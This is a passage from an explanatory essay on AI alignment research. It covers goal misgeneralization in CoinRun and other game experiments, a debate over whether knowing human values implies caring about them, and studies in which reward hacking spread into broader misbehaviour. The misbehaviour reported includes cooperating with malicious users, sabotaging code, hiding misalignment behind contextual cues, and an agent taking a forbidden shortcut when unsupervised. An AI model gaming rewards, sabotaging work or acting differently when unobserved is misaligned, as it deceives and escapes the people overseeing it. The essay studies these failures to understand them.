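Experiments with small networks and arcade-style games came two years later. They are now mainly of historical interest, as the first clean demonstrations that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used games that generate new levels automatically. One was CoinRun, which OpenAI researchers had introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, and only the coin earns a reward.

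Langosco and colleagues left the reward alone and moved the coin. They made similar changes in three other tests.

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the right end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Cheese always in a maze's top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89 percent of the time |
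| Twice as many chests as keys; reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies in the new levels. Its skills had carried over but its goal had not, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which an agent gets stuck or dies. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, the CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward it was trained for.

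An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, and the standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59 percent figure might have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin but lacked the skill to reach it reliably.

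To find out what the agent had learned to pursue instead, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Its training method, PPO, uses two networks: an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. The actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

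Placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of a level could find them everywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region. This remedy also requires the designer to suspect which feature to vary, as with the mug robot and the red shelves.

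An agent's behavior always fits many descriptions, so saying that it "wants" something requires a definition. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path through a simple grid. The first was that an agent was trying to reach some square, and the second was that a device with no goal produced the path. When an agent went to the place where the goal used to be, its path was about eight million times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. When an agent got stuck after starting from a new place, its path was about 20 times as likely under the second. The calculation is feasible only in very small worlds. The experiments confirm that learned goals can go wrong, but they don't confirm the 2019 account of mesa-optimizers, because they don't show that any of these networks had learned to search.

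### Does knowing human values help?

The difference between modeling an objective and internalizing it matters for a later dispute about language models. Writers at MIRI had emphasized how hard it would be to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. By 2023, GPT-4 could judge everyday moral questions about as well as most people. Matthew Barnett, who had suggested the game with keys and chests in 2019, argued in 2023 that this counted against MIRI's view, since developers could now obtain a fairly good function by asking a language model. Barnett concluded that turning human values into something a program can consult had proved much easier than MIRI's writings suggested, but did not accuse MIRI of predicting that advanced AI would fail to understand people.

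Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and others replied that a system can know people's values without caring about them. Yudkowsky and Bensinger had given much the same reply to Hibbard and Davis.

Barnett is right about the outer problem. Bostrom's programmer had to define happiness in code, which nobody has to do anymore. But a language model's judgments are still a proxy, and a proxy that works on ordinary cases can fail when another system optimizes against it, as frozen reward models did in Atari games. The reply is right about the inner problem, because the agent on the three-by-three grid knows which corner its designers want and uses that knowledge to keep its own goal.

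But the reply doesn't address the question of timing that Bensinger had raised against Davis. A language model learns a great deal about human values from text before its developers train it to act as an assistant. If it has no settled goals at that point, the developers may have the chance that Bensinger doubted they would get, to give an AI a goal after it understands that goal but before it has another. Hubinger and colleagues had described a similar possibility, in which training makes a system's objective point to a concept the system already has. They also gave a reason for pessimism. Once a system understands the base objective, it can score well whatever its own goal is, so training does less to shape that goal. Which of these happens depends on how models are actually trained, and GPT-4's answers to moral questions can't settle it.

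### When gaming spreads

Langosco and colleagues treated reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization as distinct problems, but results from 2025 and 2026 connect them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage code, including code written for the study. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behavior "emergent misalignment".

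*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern in its own training runs. Misalignment rose clearly when a model began to hack its reward, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

One could conclude that the earlier account was right. On this reading, the bad goals arose because the reward reinforced cheating, and fixing the reward would have prevented both the cheating and the bad goals. Since leading models game their tasks at least sometimes in most tests, faulty rewards would then matter even more than people thought in 2016.

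In *Shallow Beliefs*, however, some models were trained with "inoculation prompts", instructions that present hacking as acceptable in that setting. These models scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to hack. Training still rewarded hacking, but the models generalized differently from it. So the reward alone doesn't determine what a model becomes, which was the central claim of 2019. The CoinRun agent had also learned a wrong goal from a faultless reward. Gaming and wrongly learned goals are therefore different failures, but the first can cause the second.

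It is less clear that these language models have acquired a goal in the 2019 sense, meaning a single objective that a model searches for ways to achieve. A model that helps malicious users in one test and sabotages code in another may instead have picked up a general habit of behaving badly.

It is also not easy to change what a model learns from hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* also trained a model on invented documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief when asked directly, held to it in debate and under adversarial prompts, and described its own hacking more favorably. But the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment when it later learned to hack. Here again, the model's stated beliefs were a poor guide to how training would affect its behavior.

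Other remedies may only appear to work. In the Anthropic study, ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only when some contextual cue is present. Similarly, the gridworld agent took the forbidden shortcut when its supervisor was absent, but in that case the designers knew which cue to remove.
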